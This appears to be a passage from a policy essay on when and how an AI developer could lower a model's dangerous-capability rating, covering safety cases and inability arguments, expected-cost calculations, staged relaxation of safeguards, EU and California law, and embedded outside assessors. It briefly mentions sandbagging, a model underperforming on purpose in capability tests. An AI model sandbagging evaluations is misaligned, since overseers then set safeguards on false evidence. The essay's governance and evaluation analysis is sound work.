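A developer that wants to lower a rating has to set out its evidence so that others can check it. Companies in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

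### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted safety cases to AI and described four kinds of argument, illustrated by a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is a baby (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference). Only an inability argument supports a lower capability classification, because the other three can hold even if the model is fully capable of the harm.

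An inability argument consists of six claims and fails if any of them is false. Several refer to proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous one.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have found the main ways an unrestricted model could help cause the harm | Expert studies of likely attacks | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
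| A model that fails the proxy tasks could not help in those ways | Results from people with known skills | The developer chose tasks that the model does badly |
| The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning | Scores and full transcripts | The training examples were too few or too poor |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability | Positive controls | The model could succeed by a method the examples don't show |
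| The model will stay incapable while the decision applies | A wide margin, monitoring, forecasts | Someone builds better software or trains the model further |
| The testers are about as good as real attackers | A comparison of skills, budgets and motives | Attackers find better software than the testers did |

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. One threat they consider is that a model could help someone without technical skills attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. They propose testing for this with two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. To set the passing scores, testers measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. The developer then has to show that the model does not raise a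 non-expert to the apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest routes to harm first, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The paper also lists "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly, and scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines them. Some claims remain assumptions, including the claim that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only ways to underestimate a model. If each of the six claims in the table had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%. A false claim would leave the developer without a valid argument, though it wouldn't make the model dangerous.

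The argument fails at the third claim for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity rating because the model has already built working exploits. A laboratory trial could strengthen the second claim for the model's biological rating by showing how well its test results predict how much it helps beginners.

Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be very strong for weak models such as GPT-2, but they expect a model that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers to rely on these arguments early on but not in the long run, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects the arguments to fail eventually for sufficiently advanced systems. Inability arguments are therefore more promising grounds for lowering the rating of a small or filtered model than that of a new flagship.

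Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases usually justify a finished model instead of guiding how the developer builds it. Engineers trust an aircraft partly because it didn't crash in tests, but also because of decisions they made throughout its design. Without a record of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision someone has already made. A developer can partly answer this objection if it filtered its training data, but not if its only evidence is a set of low scores.

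### Weighing the two mistakes

An illustrative calculation shows how a panel could compare the harm from wrongly lowering a rating with the cost of needlessly keeping it high. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the model is capable, as there was after the negative test in the earlier worked example. If it is capable, removing the safeguards would raise the yearly chance of severe harm by 0.5 percentage points, and the harm would cost $100 billion. The expected yearly cost of removing the safeguards is:

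0.08 × 0.005 × $100 billion = $40 million

On these figures, removing the safeguards is worthwhile only if it benefits users and the developer by more than $40 million a year. If monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, in line with OpenAI's estimate, a company that spends $200 million a year on computing for the monitored work would save $40 million a year by ending the monitoring, before counting any benefit to users.

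The panel can also use the benefit to calculate the highest acceptable probability that the model is capable. If removing the safeguards is worth $100 million a year, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm as long as that probability is below 20%. If it is worth $10 million, the probability has to be below 2%.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Expected yearly cost |
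|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| A better test leaves only a 2% chance that the model is capable | $10 million |
| The test is a year old, and the chance has risen to 17% | $85 million |
| The yearly chance of harm rises by 0.05 points instead of 0.5 | $4 million |
| The loss is $1 trillion | $400 million |
| The loss is $1 billion | $0.4 million |

The last row uses the limit in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. That framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The limit in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is far higher.

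Better tests help only with the first input, the probability that the model is capable. The other two depend on judgements about attackers and about disasters that have never happened. Goemans and colleagues prefer to describe acceptable risk in words, because they think a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve.

Even a rough calculation can show whether more evidence is worth paying for. In the main example, if a new trial would identify three-quarters of the capable models that earlier tests missed, running it before removing the safeguards would avoid $30 million a year in expected harm. For comparison, Active Site's trial of laboratory work cost $1.9 million.

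Multiplying probabilities by losses is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the possible harm is the end of humanity, its severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability dominates the calculation. British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. By that standard, a developer could not remove safeguards merely because they cost $41 million a year and prevented $40 million of expected harm.

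### When nobody can restore the safeguards

The developer of a closed model can limit its exposure by retesting the model and restoring the safeguards if the test finds the dangerous capability. If it retests after three months, the expected cost by then is about $12 million in the main example.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't act on a later test. In the earlier worked example, the probability that an unchanged model is capable rose from 8% to 68% over ten years, which here gives an expected cost of about $2 billion over that period. This overstates the cost if other models come to offer the same help. An open release may also benefit people for ten years, so it could still be worthwhile. But the developer has to rely on a ten-year forecast, while the developer of a closed model needs a forecast that holds only until the next test.

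Even for a closed model, restoring the safeguards can't take back working instructions that someone obtained, or weights that someone stole, while the safeguards were relaxed. Developers should therefore relax security for the weights last.

### A downgrade in stages

Before testing begins, the developer should state what result would lower the rating. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) summarises complaints that companies define their thresholds so loosely that reasonable observers could disagree about what counts as meaningful help with a weapon. It also cites UK government guidance that thresholds should be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them.

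METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, presumes that a model is in the high biological tier if it scores about as well as models that companies have already placed there as a precaution. Future evidence, such as a laboratory uplift trial, can overturn this presumption. To make the rule usable, a developer would also need to specify who takes part in the trial and how much the model may help them.

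The criteria should include a safety margin. METR suggests basing the margin partly on how far past tests underestimated models' capabilities. Clymer and colleagues recommend also testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions is probably far below the threshold, whereas one that fails only the hardest may be close to it.

If the model meets the criteria, the developer can relax its safeguards in stages. It might first lift the filters for verified biologists or security researchers, then block fewer ambiguous requests for everyone, and only later end the extra monitoring. METR's draft describes a similar order for new models, starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results come in. A lower rating would end the obligation to keep the safeguards, so the developer would have to make the downgrade provisional until it had completed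 every stage.

A first stage without incidents among verified users is weak evidence that wider access is safe. But these users are skilled and motivated, so their best work with the model is useful evidence of its capability. If a biologist gets much more out of the model than the testers did, the tests underestimated the model.

The downgrade should also have an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues propose that each safety case cover a fixed "deployment window", which a developer can extend only after a new assessment, as nuclear plants do to renew their licences. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. But it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The first exception would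 be risky for a downgraded model if OpenAI looked only for changes to the model itself. In the main example, new methods alone would raise the probability that an unchanged model is capable from 8% to about 13% in six months.

Some events should restore the old rating before the expiry date. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it already records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For a downgrade, these conditions could include a retest that finds the dangerous capability, a documented case of serious help to an attacker, or a new technique that improves similar models' capabilities by more than the safety margin. If the developer relied on a comparison with another model, a higher rating for that model should also restore the old rating. METR's draft gives a developer six months to find a new reference model or complete a full assessment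 after the old reference loses its status. Six months is reasonable for a full assessment, but too long to leave a possibly dangerous model without safeguards.

A safer procedure would restore the safeguards immediately and investigate afterwards, as US officials can do when they temporarily put a drug in Schedule I. Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it. If restoration is automatic, nobody has to argue for it while customers are complaining. After a downgrade, the developer can also leave the old filters running without letting them block anything, so that it can see which requests they would have stopped and turn blocking back on quickly.

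### Who should decide

A developer saves money when its model's rating is lowered, but other people would bear most of the cost of a mistake. If a company had to pay for only $5 billion of the $100 billion loss in the main example, its expected cost would be $2 million a year, compared with $40 million for society as a whole. Even an honest company would therefore remove safeguards much too early if it considered only its own finances.

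European Union law gives part of this decision to a public authority. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. When the developer notifies the European Commission of such a model, it can argue under Article 52 that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after that designation if it has objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

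Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, which doesn't profit from the outcome, decides whether to remove a model's systemic-risk designation, and the developer must present new evidence. But the Commission only has to consider the developer's request and can decline to reassess the model. The designation also covers systemic risk as a whole, so a developer can't use Article 52 to lower a model's biological rating while keeping its cybersecurity rating.

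California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has no procedure for downgrading a model because the state doesn't rate individual models. The act applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and it requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days. That would reveal a change to the framework's thresholds, but not necessarily a decision to move one model below an unchanged threshold.

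Outside experts could check a developer's decision even where no regulator does, provided they have enough access and freedom to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They assess whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work, so they won't review capability ratings. But the terms of the arrangement show how much independence a leading developer currently accepts.

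Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

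These terms are better than those of some earlier reviews. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies under review had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed.

Critics still think the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have any substantive conversation. OpenAI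 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The most useful employees to interview about a downgrade might be those who think the rating should stay high. They may know about an elicitation method that the testers didn't try or a result that the company left out of its report. A reviewer who can speak only to people the company has approved could easily miss these employees.

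The assessors' own interests also matter. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but an organisation that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

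*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Reports on a downgrade should come out before it takes effect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a company shouldn't be allowed to remove safeguards while assessors' objections are still private.

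Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", so that regulators hear both sides before deciding, as in a trial. Regulators could fund these experts so that the developer neither chooses nor pays them. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Even so, an opposing case seems particularly useful for a downgrade, because the developer knows its model best and has an incentive to look for favourable evidence. The procedure could also require the developer and an independent body to agree before a rating falls, but allow either to restore it.

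### The case against a heavy procedure

A careful review, like Active Site's trial, can take so long that developers have released stronger models by the end. Suppose relaxing safeguards would bring $100 million a year in benefits and $40 million a year in expected harm. A six-month review that ended in approval would avoid $20 million of expected harm but forgo $50 million in benefits. Some of that loss would fall on researchers whose legitimate work the filters interrupt. A permanent review body could also build up a backlog, as the panel that hears appeals over US government secrets did.

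Elaborate paperwork may not improve the decision. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Feakins and colleagues, argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. OpenAI wants structured safety documents to be compulsory for certain advanced training runs, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

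If ratings never fall and every new model is rated High, the label no longer helps staff or users identify which models need the most care. A workable way to lower ratings could also make developers more willing to rate a model High while they are still unsure, because they would know they could remove the rating later.

These are good reasons to match the amount of review to the possible harm and to how easily the developer can reverse the decision. A closed model that is far below a threshold might need only a short independent check, while a model near a biological threshold would need much more, especially if the developer plans to publish its weights.

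METR's draft provides a lighter process for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, within a negligible margin of error, and introduce no new kinds of risk. This process would need to change before it could support a downgrade. Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as the earlier model without a full assessment under the EU's code of practice, provided the developer knows them well and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. Anthropic could in principle use Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 with precautionary ASL-3 protections. A new model that matched it might be equally safe with the same protections, but that wouldn't justify lowering the new model's capability rating.
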